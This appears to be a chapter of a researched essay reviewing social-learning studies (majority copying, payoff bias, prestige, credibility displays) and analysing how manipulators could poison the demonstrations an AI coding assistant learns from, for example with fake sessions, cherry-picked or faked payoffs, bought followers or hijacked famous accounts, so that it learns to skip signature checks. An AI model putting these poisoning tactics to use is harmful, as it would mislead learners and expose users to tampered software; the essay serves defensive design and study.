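In a companion experiment with two lines, Muthukrishna and colleagues told participants that a computer had replaced some of the displayed answers with random ones. Participants trusted the display only slightly less, changing their answer about 16% of the time when every vote was real and 11% when 40% of the votes were random. The random votes didn't favor any one answer, so they mostly diluted the majority. People who discount random votes this little, even when warned, may not discount coordinated false votes much better, especially if nobody warns them.

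### When groups become rigid

In these experiments, the people who supplied the votes were not watching the learners. Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland, in *Social learning strategies regulate the wisdom and madness of interactive crowds*, studied what happens when everyone watches everyone else. They analysed the choices of 699 people who played three slot machines online for 70 rounds, some alone and others in groups. Group members saw how many others had picked each machine in the previous round. One machine was the best for the first 40 rounds, but in round 41 one of the two worse machines became the best.

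Toyokawa and colleagues measured conformity with an exponent θ. The social pull of each machine was roughly proportional to the number of people who had just chosen it, raised to the power θ. An exponent of one means unbiased copying, and a larger one means conformity. The average exponent was about 1.65 when the machines were easy to tell apart and about 3.0 when they were moderately hard to tell apart. If a group splits 60 to 40 between two machines, the more popular one gets about 66% of the social pull with the lower exponent and 77% with the higher one.

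In simulations based on the fitted behaviour, larger groups were more accurate than smaller ones at every level of difficulty before the best machine changed. After the change, large groups still did better in about 60% of simulations of the easy version, but small groups did better in about 70% of simulations of the moderate version, because large groups tended to stay with the machine that used to be best. People gave social information only about 30% of the weight in their decisions, and some avoided popular machines or chose at random, which kept most groups from getting completely stuck on one machine.

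A manipulator could exploit the rigidity of majority-following without outvoting a well-informed group. If a once-harmless shortcut becomes dangerous, the majority will already be using it, so the manipulator only needs to add enough votes to slow the switch away from it.

### Is it conformity or only copying?

Some researchers doubt that people have much of a conformist bias outside the laboratory. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, invited visitors at Edinburgh Zoo to answer questions on cards by writing or drawing. They varied the share of written answers among the 16 cards on display from none to all, and analysed 738 of the cards that visitors filled in. Visitors wrote more often when more of the displayed answers were written, but the relationship was close to a straight line, with no sign that visitors exaggerated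 the majority. Visitors also slightly preferred writing. Even without a conformist bias, this preference and linear copying could make a group more uniform. Claidière and colleagues calculated that together they would bring the share of written answers to roughly 80% if each session's cards became the next session's display.

Another objection is that an S-shaped curve can arise without conformity. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, found such curves in simulated populations of 100 individuals when everyone copied at random from the same small subgroup, and also when everyone preferred one of the two acts. Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, replied that the assumptions were faulty or applied only in special cases. In the simulations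 with a preferred act, for example, every run had started with an even split and the preferred act had then spread. The left half of the curve therefore came from runs in which individuals preferred one act and the right half from runs in which they preferred the other. When Smaldino and colleagues varied the starting split, the S shape disappeared. In a 2018 rejoinder, Acerbi and colleagues accepted some of these points but maintained that their findings still mattered, and a 2019 correction withdrew one inference about a study of great tits.

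The dispute matters less for the experiments of Efferson and Muthukrishna, which recorded what each person saw and then chose. Acerbi and colleagues accept that some laboratory evidence is convincing, but they note that participants could freely read the whole vote from a screen, which people can seldom do elsewhere. Muthukrishna and colleagues argue that the usual two-option experiments understate the bias. These findings suggest that people can use a vote count well when given one, but it is uncertain how often they do anything similar in daily life. The distinction is important for a learner's safety because linear copying leaves q unchanged and gives no protection. An engineer can still program a majority rule into a machine, whether or not people follow one.

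### What a manipulator must do

To defeat the rule, a manipulator has to make the bad act the most common one in the sample the learner consults, which may be much smaller than the whole body of data. The 60 honest sessions in the example all concerned the same choice. If only five honest developers have ever installed a particular package, three fake sessions are enough for an expected tie. A manipulator will therefore look for rare situations. The engineers can raise the number of honest sessions by pooling data from similar packages, but the pool may then include developers for whom a different act is best.

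The manipulator can also exploit how the learner groups acts. Suppose the 48 developers who check signatures use four different tools, 12 to each, while the other 12 developers skip the check. If the learner treats each tool as a separate act, one fake session makes skipping the most common choice. If it counts all four as checking, the manipulator needs 37 fake sessions.

It also helps manipulators to choose a question on which the learner has little evidence of its own, since Morgan's participants were most willing to follow the majority when they were unsure. A learner that can see results might consult the majority only when the payoffs are tied, a strategy called payoff conformity. But a bad act whose harm appears late can produce such a tie, and the learner then follows the majority again.

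## When does copying the successful protect a learner?

Unlike the majority rule, payoff bias takes results into account, so a learner with this bias can pick out a good act that hardly anyone uses. This helps only if the results it sees are true. If manipulators can fake theirs, the learner may do worse than if it copied someone at random.

### Comparing payoffs in a sample of three

*Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory* (McElreath, Bell and colleagues, 2008) puts payoff bias and the majority rule into the same model. The model has two acts, a good one that brings a high payoff with probability *a* and a bad one that does so with a smaller probability *b*. A learner watches three randomly chosen demonstrators and sees each one's act and whether its payoff was high or low.

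A learner with payoff bias adopts the act with the higher average payoff in the sample. If the averages are equal, it copies one of the three demonstrators at random. A learner with payoff conformity does the same, except that it breaks ties by following the majority. When all three demonstrators do the same thing, the learner copies them under every rule, so the rules differ only in mixed samples. The table gives the learner's chance of adopting the good act in each mixed sample.

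| Payoffs of the good act | Payoffs of the bad act | Majority rule | Payoff bias | Payoff conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| high, high | low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| high, low | high | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| high, low | low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| low, low | high | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| low, low | low | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| high | high, high | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| high | high, low | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| high | low, low | 0 | 1 | 1 |
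| low | low, low | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| low | at least one high | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, two people perform the good act and one of them is unlucky. The one person who performs the bad act happens to do well, so a learner using either payoff rule copies that person. In the eighth and ninth rows, one successful person performing the good act outweighs two people performing the bad one, which never happens under the majority rule.

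McElreath and colleagues also describe a simpler version of payoff bias, in which learning changes the share of the good act from q to

q + q(1 − q)β,

where β is the strength of the bias. Unlike the majority rule's 2q − 1, β stays positive however rare the good act is, as long as the good act really does appear to pay more. Suppose that 60% of demonstrators are manipulators who show the bad act, everyone else shows the good one, and all the payoffs are true, with a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. By the table, a learner with payoff bias adopts the good act 63% of the time, compared with 40% for an unbiased copier and 35% for a learner that follows the majority.

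### Which rule wins when payoffs are true

McElreath and colleagues simulated 5,000 generations of a population to find out which strategies would spread when the better act sometimes switched. Individual learners competed with unbiased copiers, majority followers and the two kinds of payoff learner. In most conditions, one of the payoff strategies eliminated all the others. Individual learning won when the environment changed very fast, unless the benefit of choosing well was too small to outweigh the disadvantage of learning individually. Following the majority won only when the environment hardly ever changed.

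Payoff conformity did better than plain payoff bias in fairly stable environments, where the good act has time to become common. It did worse just after a change, because the majority was still doing what used to be right. Payoff conformity also did better when the good act usually succeeded (a above one half). McElreath and colleagues were unsure why. One possible reason, based on the table, is that when success is common, one person can easily have a perfect record, while two people more often have a failure between them, so plain payoff bias tends to favour whichever act has fewer demonstrators.

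The payoff strategies could work even without individual learners, on whom copiers in Rogers' model depend. As long as people behave differently from one another, a learner can learn from their results instead of experimenting itself.

*Model 19*, the next chapter of Mesoudi's tutorial, makes payoff bias even stronger. Its payoff learners adopt the correct act if any of n demonstrators shows it, so they succeed with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance that each demonstrator shows the correct act. With three demonstrators, that is 99% when q is 0.8 and 49% when q is 0.2. In the default simulation, they beat majority followers and unbiased copiers, mainly because they recovered faster after a change. Unbiased copying, which carried no penalty, won when the environment was stable or when learning alone was reliable. Conformity won when the penalty was high for identifying the correct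 act and low for identifying the majority. But the model assumes that payoff learners always recognise the correct act when they see it, and a manipulator tries to prevent that recognition.

### What people do when they can see both

McElreath and colleagues also ran an experiment with 163 students at the University of California, Davis. The students played farmers in groups of four to seven and chose between planting wheat and potatoes for 60 rounds. One crop yielded 13 units on average and the other 10, and the better crop could change every 15 rounds. Yields also varied at random, more on some farms than on others. After the first round on each farm, students could open boxes on the screen to see what each group member had planted in the previous round and how much it had yielded. The software recorded which boxes they opened.

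The researchers then fitted five models of learning to about 7,900 choices. A form of payoff conformity fitted best by a clear margin. Students compared the average yields of the two crops, and when these were close they tended to choose the more popular crop. Reliance on yields rose steeply once the averages differed by more than about one unit. Popularity had a mild effect, with an exponent just under two on the scale that Toyokawa and colleagues used. Students attended to yields as soon as they could see them, without practice. But the model left much of their behaviour unexplained, and McElreath and colleagues caution that a single best model for the whole group doesn't mean that everyone used the same strategy.

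The experiment made payoff bias unusually easy, because the screen showed accurate yields that nobody could misreport, and each yield came from a single choice of crop. Outside a laboratory, success usually has many possible causes. McElreath and colleagues give the example of a healthy neighbour, whose health might come from diet, religion or close family ties. Someone who copies all three may pick up habits that do nothing for their health. For the same reason, a manipulator who is good at most of the job can get learners to copy a bad act along with the useful ones. For example, a developer may write programs that run fast and rarely crash, but also skip signature checks. An assistant that copies successful developers will learn to skip the checks too, even if skipping them contributed nothing to the developer's success.

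### Weighing payoffs and popularity together

Payoff conformity uses the two cues one after the other. Hong (2022), in *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution*, argues that people are more likely to weigh them together. Hong reports that during fieldwork in southwest China, people defended a healing practice by saying that many in the community used it and that it had worked for their friends.

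In Hong's model, n₁ of n demonstrators show the more common act, and the two acts have observed payoffs π₁ and π₂. If the sample contains both acts, the learner adopts the common one with probability

[(n₁ + D)w + π₁v] / [nw + (π₁ + π₂)v].

Here w is the weight on popularity, v is the weight on payoffs, and D is the strength of conformity, from zero to one. Suppose four of five demonstrators show an act with a payoff of 1 and the fifth shows an act with a payoff of 2. With equal weights and D = 0.5, the learner adopts the better act about 31% of the time, compared with 20% under unbiased copying.

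Without conformity, the better act spreads but does not take over the population. Its share settles at roughly its share of the total payoff, so an act with twice its rival's payoff ends up with about two thirds of the population. Moderate conformity can let the better act take over, because it favours that act once payoffs have made it more common. With D = 0.5, small samples and a payoff advantage of 50%, the better act took over from any starting share above zero. With D = 1 and an advantage of only 10%, the population moved towards whichever act was common at the start.

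Hong then let the weights evolve in simulated populations that had to make many such choices, with new acts arriving every ten generations. Moderate conformity evolved in most conditions. The best weight on popularity rose when new acts were usually worse than old ones and fell when they were usually better. Hong concludes that no single weight suits every situation. This is a problem for designers of AI systems, who usually can't know in advance whether a rare act is a discovery or an attack.

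### When manipulators fake their payoffs

Payoff bias looks best when nobody lies about results. Suppose that every honest demonstrator shows the good act and that a fifth of demonstrators are manipulators who show the bad one, so q = 0.8. The good act brings a high payoff 75% of the time and the bad act 25%. In a sample of three,

- all three show the good act with probability 0.512,
- two show the good act and one the bad act with probability 0.384,
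- one shows the good act and two the bad act with probability 0.096.

The remaining 0.008 is the chance that all three are manipulators, when no rule can help. A majority follower succeeds in the first two cases, so it learns the good act with probability 0.896. When payoffs are true, payoff bias succeeds in 82.8% of the samples with one manipulator and 76.6% of those with two, which gives

0.512 + 0.384 × 0.828 + 0.096 × 0.766 ≈ 0.90.

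If the manipulators always display a high payoff, regardless of the real outcome, these success rates fall to 37.5% and 25%, and the total falls to 0.68. The next table also includes the case where the bad act and the good one look equally successful.

| How often the bad act appears to succeed | Unbiased copying | Majority of 3 | Payoff bias | Payoff conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (the truth) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
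| 75% (same as the good act) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 100% (always faked) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

These numbers are illustrative, not published results. They apply the table from McElreath and colleagues to manipulators, which their study did not include.

The order reverses because a faked record is better than an honest one. In a sample of two honest demonstrators and one manipulator, the manipulator always displays a high payoff, but both honest demonstrators do so only 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). In the other 44% of cases, at least one honest demonstrator shows a low payoff, and both payoff-based rules copy the manipulator. If both honest demonstrators succeed, the averages are tied. Payoff conformity then follows the honest majority, but plain payoff bias copies one of the three at random and still picks the manipulator a third of the time. Overall, payoff bias copies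 the manipulator 62.5% of the time, payoff conformity does so 44% of the time, and the majority rule never does.

Even a partial lie about how often the bad act succeeds can make payoff-based copying do worse than the alternatives. With the other numbers unchanged, payoff bias does worse than the majority rule once the bad act appears to succeed about 28% of the time, barely above the true rate. Payoff conformity does worse than the majority rule at about 37%. Payoff bias does worse than even unbiased copying at about 62%, and payoff conformity does at about 76%.

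This example favors the majority rule because honest demonstrators all agree and manipulators are few. If manipulators are 60% of demonstrators and always fake success, a learner copies the good act only 35% of the time with the majority rule and 28% with payoff bias. When manipulators always display a high payoff and honest demonstrators sometimes fail, payoff bias does worse than copying at random however many manipulators there are, because a manipulator's displayed payoff is never lower than an honest demonstrator's and is sometimes higher.

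In this model, a manipulator can lie only about whether a payoff was high. Where payoffs are numbers, it can also exaggerate. Suppose a learner using Hong's formula, again with equal weights and D = 0.5, sees four honest demonstrators with a payoff of 1 and one manipulator. If the manipulator reports its true payoff of 0.5, the learner adopts the bad act about 15% of the time. If it claims a payoff of 20, the chance rises to about 79%. A designer can limit this by capping how much any reported payoff counts, but the learner will then undervalue a real breakthrough.

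### Misleading with true results

A manipulator can get the same effect without lying. If the bad act succeeds one time in four, the manipulator can record sessions until one succeeds, which takes about four recordings, then upload that one and delete the others. Every session the learner sees is real, but the bad act appears to succeed every time, as in the last row of the table.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a model of this kind of selection based on the tobacco industry's campaign against evidence that smoking causes cancer. In 1954 a research committee set up by the industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed the favourable research and questioned the rest. In the model, scientists compare an established treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more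 often. Those who favour the new treatment test it repeatedly and share their results, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Policymakers run no tests but hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who reads all the scientists' results and passes on only those in which the new treatment did badly.

In many simulations the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. The propagandist relies on honest, competent studies that give misleading results by chance. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, it will appear worse than the old one in about 26% of studies, so twenty scientists testing it would produce about five such results per round. With 1,000 patients per study, this would happen in fewer than one in a thousand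 studies, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to share.

Small studies and small differences between the treatments therefore helped the propagandist. Having more scientists often helped too, if each policymaker still listened to the same number of them. The policymaker then heard no more of the good evidence, while the propagandist had more results that were misleading by chance to choose from. Policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead. Something similar could happen to a learner that consults a fixed number of demonstrations from a growing pool.

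Weatherall and colleagues also considered a propagandist who pays for new studies and publishes only those that help their case. With a fixed budget, the propagandist did best by making each study as small as possible. Someone who can afford 1,000 trials of a treatment that works 55% of the time could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so failures. A single study of all 1,000 patients would probably show that the treatment succeeds more often than it fails. Sharing other people's results was often more effective than funding new studies, since it costs little and is harder to detect.

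These results suggest that a learner can protect itself by demanding complete records instead of selected ones, preferring a few large tests to many small ones, and counting each result only once, however often it is repeated. When Weatherall and colleagues prevented policymakers from counting the same study twice, the propagandist's influence shrank, especially over policymakers who consulted many scientists. A learner that knows how a source selects its results can also correct for that selection. For example, if a source reports only successes, its reports show that an act can succeed, but not how often it does.

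Someone who controls what learners see may not need to hide any failures. *When Good News Fails in Evolution* (Wu, 2026) models learners who come across acts one at a time and adopt the first that gives good news about its payoff. The news is honest, and better acts are more likely to give good news. An act's growth depends on its chance of giving good news multiplied by its exposure per user. If the good act gives good news 75% of the time and the bad act 25%, the bad act still grows faster if it gets more than three times as much exposure per user. Wu also shows that when exposure favours popular acts strongly enough, a population can stay with an inferior act indefinitely, because learners so rarely see the better one. A recommendation system that promotes popular content could cause this without a manipulator, and someone who can buy exposure could cause it deliberately.

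### When success itself is a poor measure

Copying the successful can fail even if everybody reports honestly, because people may measure the wrong thing. If the coding assistant judges success by speed, it will learn to check signatures only if all three of the developers it samples do so, which happens 51% of the time when q = 0.8. Including break-ins in the measure may not help much. If a skipped check lets in an attacker once in 1,000 installations, there is a 90% chance that 100 sessions with skipped checks will show no harm. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* calls this problem payoff ambiguity. It arises when the difference between two acts' average payoffs is small compared with how much each payoff varies.

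Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, studied the problem in 2,301 simulations of scientific communities. Each simulated scientist collected data from an artificial world and fitted a small neural network to the data as a theory. Scientists could then replace parts of their theory with parts of a colleague's. Louis and Dubova varied how strongly the scientists preferred colleagues whose theories seemed successful. They measured a theory's perceived success by how well it fitted the data its owner had collected, and its actual success by how well it predicted new data from the part of the world it was meant to explain.

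Scientists overestimated their theories even when they didn't copy one another, and more so when the world was more complex. When they had a stronger preference for copying successful colleagues, theories looked better on average, but their actual average quality fell very slightly. The worst theories improved and the best got worse. One reason was that everyone converged on similar theories and stopped exploring. Another was overfitting, because scientists copied theories that looked better than they were after matching accidents in the data they were built from.

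Louis and Dubova then searched for the social habits that would make a community's theories look as good as possible. The search produced communities with a strong preference for successful colleagues and theories flexible enough to overfit easily. Compared with communities whose settings were chosen at random, these ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only the 32nd for actual success.

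The model is much simpler than a real laboratory, because every scientist in a given simulation learned in the same way, held one theory at a time and could only fit patterns. Louis and Dubova also suggest that copying the successful suits problems where avoiding failures matters more than finding the best solution, and checking signatures is one of those problems. But copying can remove only failures that show up in the data.

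### What a manipulator must do, and what testing changes

To defeat payoff bias, a manipulator must make the bad act look more successful than the good one in the learner's sample. This can take far fewer accounts than winning a vote, since one excellent record can outweigh several ordinary ones. The difficulty depends on where the payoffs come from. A claim in a text file takes no effort to fake. To show a recording of real success, the manipulator must keep trying until an attempt succeeds, then select that one. Faking a payoff that an independent party measured may require bribing or hacking that party. The manipulator can also leave the records unaltered and pick an act whose harm comes late or falls on someone else.

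Learners can avoid relying on other people's records by measuring payoffs themselves. In *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (2026), simulated agents stopped using their neighbours' messages when their own decisions turned out badly, which kept groups accurate across a wide range of weights that agents gave to others. A manipulator can't inflate results that the learner obtains for itself. However, Louis and Dubova's simulated scientists also judged theories on data they had gathered themselves and were still too optimistic, so a learner's own test must include situations that its existing data leave out.

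For the coding assistant, the engineers could build a sealed-off test environment and plant tampered packages in it. If they test only with ordinary packages, skipping the check looks at least as good as checking, and the assistant is no better protected than in the second row of the table of faked payoffs. If every test includes a tampered package that the check would catch, checking always succeeds and skipping always fails. Payoff bias then works as well as *Model 19* assumes, and the assistant learns from the same three demonstrators to check 99% of the time. At least one demonstrator must still show the check, and the engineers must think of tampering before the manipulator does.

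## Does prestige mark a trustworthy demonstrator?

When results are hard to see, a learner can fall back on prestige bias and copy whomever other learners respect and copy. Hunting, for example, depends so much on luck that a few trips reveal little about a hunter's skill. Prestige bias helps if the other learners had good reasons for their choice, but otherwise the learner copies their mistake.

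### Deference as payment

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, explained prestige as the result of an exchange. Learning a skill such as hunting takes a long time and close contact, so learners compete for access to the best hunters. They offer help, gifts, praise and deference (giving way to someone's wishes) in return for the chance to watch and ask questions. A newcomer who can't yet judge hunting can still see who receives the gifts. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, divide the evolution of this behaviour into three steps. People first learned to rank demonstrators by skill, then began to defer to the best ones in return for access, and finally used other people's deference to improve their own rankings.

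The theory distinguishes prestige from dominance, in which people defer out of fear. Only deference that people give freely is a sign of skill. Using deference to identify skilled people also requires somebody to judge skill directly. If everyone looked only at deference, it would carry no information about skill, much as copying stops being beneficial in Rogers' model when nobody learns individually.

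Evidence that prestige tracks skill in real societies is mixed. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, review studies of Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania and the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. Hadza men with a better reputation for hunting had better aim, could draw a heavier bow and knew more about animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. Among the Tsimane, one study found that good hunters were more respected, but another found no link between prestige and knowledge of medicinal plants. Some studies in Fiji asked villagers whom they considered knowledgeable, but the answers can't show whether the villagers were right.

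Prestige can also outlast the usefulness of a skill. People in one Tsimane village still respected good hunters as hunting lost importance, but schooling and fluent Spanish now predicted who had influence at community meetings. Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that it is hard to say whether prestige and skill generally go together.

### First-order and second-order cues

A first-order cue is a feature of the demonstrator, such as age, a job title, expensive clothes or a confident manner. A second-order cue is how other learners treat the demonstrator, such as whom they watch, help and copy. Jiménez and Mesoudi consider second-order cues much harder to fake. Anyone can act confident, but it is difficult to make a whole village pay attention. They make an exception for generosity, a first-order cue, because it is hard to give away what one doesn't have.

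AI training data can contain both kinds of cue. For the coding assistant, a degree or job title in a developer's profile is a first-order cue. Follower counts, citations and stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, are second-order cues. But the argument that attention is hard to fake assumes that each admirer is a real person whom others can see. A follower count may include the developer's own accounts, and someone may star a project because it is useful or funny, or to find it again later.

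### How attention feeds on itself

Second-order cues have another weakness even when no one is dishonest, because people who attract attention become more likely to attract more. *Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) compared the two kinds of cue in simulations of 100 agents who could perform either of two equally good acts. In the first-order version, ten agents had a fixed prestige ten times that of the others. In the second-order version, all agents started equal, and an agent's prestige was the number of times others had chosen to copy it.

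In the second-order version, a few agents gained most of the prestige, although nobody had any skill to admire. The population also became less stable. When agents often switched acts at random, the most popular act changed more frequently than in the first-order version, and with a strong prestige bias more than 80% of the population sometimes switched in a single step. Nakata and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the inequality in prestige, since most of the others could follow when one much-copied agent switched.

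Egozi and Ram (2024) show in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* that, under simplifying assumptions, this process is equivalent to drawing balls from an urn and returning each with another of the same colour, so early luck affects every later draw. Suppose two equally skilled developers start with one follower each, and each newcomer picks a developer with probability proportional to that developer's follower count. In the long run, the first developer's share is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%, so there is a one-in-five chance that one developer ends up with more than 90% of the followers.

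In Egozi and Ram's full model, copiers consider both success and the number of previous copiers. Success still determines how many copiers a demonstrator gets on average, but prestige makes the actual number depend much more on luck. If α is the weight on success, from zero to one, a population of N people behaves roughly as if it had only

Nₑ = αN + (1 − α)

members. Chance matters more in small populations, so a better act is more likely to disappear by accident. If s is the act's advantage in success and x is its starting share, the chance that it eventually takes over is about

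[1 − exp(−2sNₑx)] / [1 − exp(−2sNₑ)].

If a tenth of a population of 1,000 performs an act with a 1% advantage, the act takes over about 86% of the time when copiers look only at success, but only 21% of the time when α is 0.1. When α is 0.01, it takes over 11% of the time, hardly more than the 10% for an act with no advantage.

Prestige can still help a learner. When Egozi and Ram let each copier choose the best weight for its own position in the queue, later copiers relied more on prestige and made much smaller errors than copiers with a fixed weight. This worked because earlier copiers had relied more on success. However, the formula for the best weight used the ideal value of the trait, which a real learner wouldn't know.

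### Do people use prestige sensibly?

Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, tested whether people take into account where prestige comes from. They recruited 269 people for an online quiz of 100 questions, which participants took in groups of up to ten. For each question, participants could answer or ask to copy someone else in the group. Prestige was the number of times others had copied a person during the first 40 questions. The conditions differed in what copiers could see:

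- In one condition, early copiers saw only random ID numbers, so the counts were meaningless. Later copiers, who could look at either the counts or the ID numbers, showed no clear preference.
- In another, early copiers saw scores, so the counts reflected skill. Later copiers could again choose between counts and ID numbers, and strongly preferred the counts.
- In the last, early copiers saw scores and later copiers could look at either scores or counts. They preferred scores.

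People therefore used prestige when it reflected success and they had no direct information about success. Once they looked at it, they picked the most-copied person available about 98% of the time. But average scores were 70% in both conditions with useful information and 67% in the one without, a difference too small to be reliable. Most participants rarely copied. The three best players in the experiment were all in the condition with ID numbers, where nobody could see how good they were, and others copied them only two, three and five times.

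The participants had also taken part in the first round, so they knew what early copiers had been able to see, whereas someone who comes across a follower count online usually doesn't. Brand and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which participants designed virtual arrowheads and saw invented figures for how long others had looked at each design. Participants relied on these figures as much as on real scores. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that people may have become used to the viewing times, because scores appeared only in the last of three rounds.

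*Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whom people copy when information about skill is poor. The 800 participants judged whether a screen showed more blue or yellow dots. After ten rounds alone, each spent 40 rounds making a judgement and then choosing a group member to copy. A table showed how often the group had copied each member and how accurate that member had been over the last one, three, five or ten rounds.

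Participants relied on prestige most when it was least informative. They gave it over three times as much weight as accuracy when they saw only one round of results, but less than half as much when they saw ten. Relying on prestige seems reasonable when a single result reveals little, but the people they were following had the same poor information. With only one round of results, the link between prestige and skill was weak, and several unskilled participants became prestigious.

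They also exaggerated differences in prestige. A person's influence from prestige was proportional to the number of times others had copied them, raised to the power 2.76, so someone copied twice as often had nearly seven times as much. In a simulation without differences in skill or location, an exponent of 1.5 was enough to make everyone defer to a single individual. When the exponent could evolve in a simulation where skill varied, it settled at around 3, which suggests that such a strong response can be beneficial. But prestige in that simulation came only from people who were trying to find skilled demonstrators, and nobody could buy it.

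### Does prestige carry over to other subjects?

Someone who is good at one thing may be bad at another, so it matters how far their influence extends. Henrich and colleagues expect it to extend widely, because learners copy many of a successful person's habits at once, as with the healthy neighbour in the previous section. A girl who wants to become a great hunter may copy the best hunter's prayer and the charcoal on his face, and may also listen to him on subjects unrelated to hunting.

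Experiments suggest that people are more selective than this. In *Prestige-biased cultural learning* (2012), Chudek, Heller and colleagues showed 23 three- and four-year-olds a video of two adults playing with a toy while two bystanders watched only one of them. Ten seconds of this attention more than doubled the odds that the children would later copy that adult's choices. In a second study with 48 children, the bystanders watched one adult either using objects or choosing food and drink. The children copied that adult about 69% of the time in the same kind of activity, but 52% of the time in the other kind, which is no better than chance. Only 12 of the 48 could say whom the bystanders had watched, so the children may not have known why they preferred one adult.

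These samples are small, and a later study that Jiménez and Mesoudi describe found that bystanders' attention made no difference to whether children copied an adult's pointless actions. Adults also seem to consider the subject in which someone earned their prestige. *Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021) tested this directly. Participants preferred demonstrators who had gained their prestige in the relevant subject, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, an overview of experiments on cultural evolution. In a study of volunteer groups in Cornwall, members chose their best quiz player rather than their most respected member to answer a bonus round.

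An AI developer could copy this caution by counting attention separately for each subject, since a general follower count combines attention from all of them. A programmer may have thousands of followers because of a popular game, which is no reason to trust how they install packages.

### Can originality identify people who think for themselves?

If people mostly pay attention to whoever others pay attention to, a learner might do better by seeking out people who disagree with the crowd. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* models this with agents who forecast a yes-or-no outcome. Informed agents gather their own evidence and are right 52% of the time. Followers adopt the majority opinion among the people they listen to, and regularly replace the one with the worst recent record.

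This way of choosing reduces the influence of the informed agents, although they are slightly more accurate than the followers. Followers tend to be wrong together, so a mistake hardly changes their ranking, but an informed agent is often wrong alone and loses its audience. Eventually almost nobody listens to the informed agents, and followers do about as well as if they tossed a coin.

Followers did better when they gave extra credit for forecasts that differed from the average of those they heard. Informed agents regained an audience, and followers became more accurate than the informed agents by combining their independent opinions. But followers who favored originality too strongly ignored other followers who had already combined many opinions. When strategies could evolve, informed agents and followers who preferred original opinions coexisted only if having an audience was moderately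 valuable. Nobody gathered information if an audience was worth too little, and agents who preferred original opinions died out if it was worth too much, because their own audiences were smaller.

However, an anti-conformist can easily appear original by asking around and adopting the minority opinion, without gathering any evidence. When the simulations included this strategy, anti-conformists drew away the informed agents' audience, and followers lost their advantage. The advantage returned when informed agents were right more often. If followers are right with a probability q above one half, an agent who always contradicts them is right with probability 1 − q, so others eventually recognize it by its poor record.

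Originality is therefore useful only with a record of results informative enough to expose impostors. For example, a developer who says that signature checks are a waste of time may seem refreshingly independent for years.

### Earning, buying and borrowing attention

To defeat prestige bias, a manipulator needs to be, or appear to be, someone others follow. The slowest way is to earn attention by doing good work. This can take years, and the learner benefits from good demonstrations in the meantime, but a learner that looks only at prestige won't notice when a respected developer begins to deceive.

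Buying attention is quicker, and it works best early. In the urn example, suppose an honest developer has one follower and a manipulator has one real follower and eight fake ones. If newcomers look only at the counts, the manipulator can expect 90% of the followers in the long run, most of them real people. If both started with 500 real followers, nine fake ones would raise the manipulator's expected share only from 50% to 50.4%. New subjects and new packages, where nobody has many followers yet, are therefore the cheapest to attack.

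Buying followers gives a manipulator more influence over a learner that exaggerates differences in prestige. Suppose nine honest developers each have ten followers and a manipulator has 20. A learner that follows people in proportion to their followers picks the manipulator 18% of the time. With the exponent of 2.76 from the dot experiment, and no information about accuracy, it picks the manipulator 43% of the time, or 70% if the manipulator buys ten more followers. Engineers can reduce the exponent, or count only followers who had a chance to see results, like the early copiers in the quiz who had access to scores.

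A manipulator can also use someone else's fame to get attention, for instance by breaking into a famous developer's account or putting a famous name on a bad demonstration. A famous name doesn't always help. In one experiment that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, people liked quotations no better when the researchers credited them to someone like Van Gogh instead of an invented "Winston Perkins", perhaps because judging a quotation takes no expertise. In another, exploratory analyses suggested that anti-vaccination messages affected people's decisions particularly strongly when they came from doctors. The manipulator may not need to impersonate anyone. If most developers copy the same person, a manipulator who persuades that person to skip the signature check can reach those developers through an honest demonstrator.

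## Can a demonstrator's own actions prove sincerity?

A famous developer who recommends skipping signature checks may be lying, and a learner who relies on prestige bias cannot tell. The learner could check whether the developer skips them on a computer the developer cares about. In 2009 Joseph Henrich, who had helped to develop the theory of prestige, argued that people evolved to look for this kind of evidence because it protects them from manipulators. He called it a credibility-enhancing display, meaning an action that would harm a demonstrator who did not believe their own claims.

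### Why speech made deception cheap

Henrich argues that before language, learners could go only by what others did, so anyone who wanted to mislead a watcher had to do the worse thing themselves and suffer the consequences. This was seldom worthwhile, so watchers could copy without worrying much about motives. Speech let people mislead others without suffering those consequences, because a person can recommend one thing and do another.

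Henrich illustrated the problem with a prestigious forager who knows that grey mushrooms are good food and blue ones are not. Without language, the forager could steer others towards the blue mushrooms only by eating them, but a forager who can talk can praise the blue ones and quietly keep the grey ones. The forager's prestige makes the lie more harmful because more people listen.

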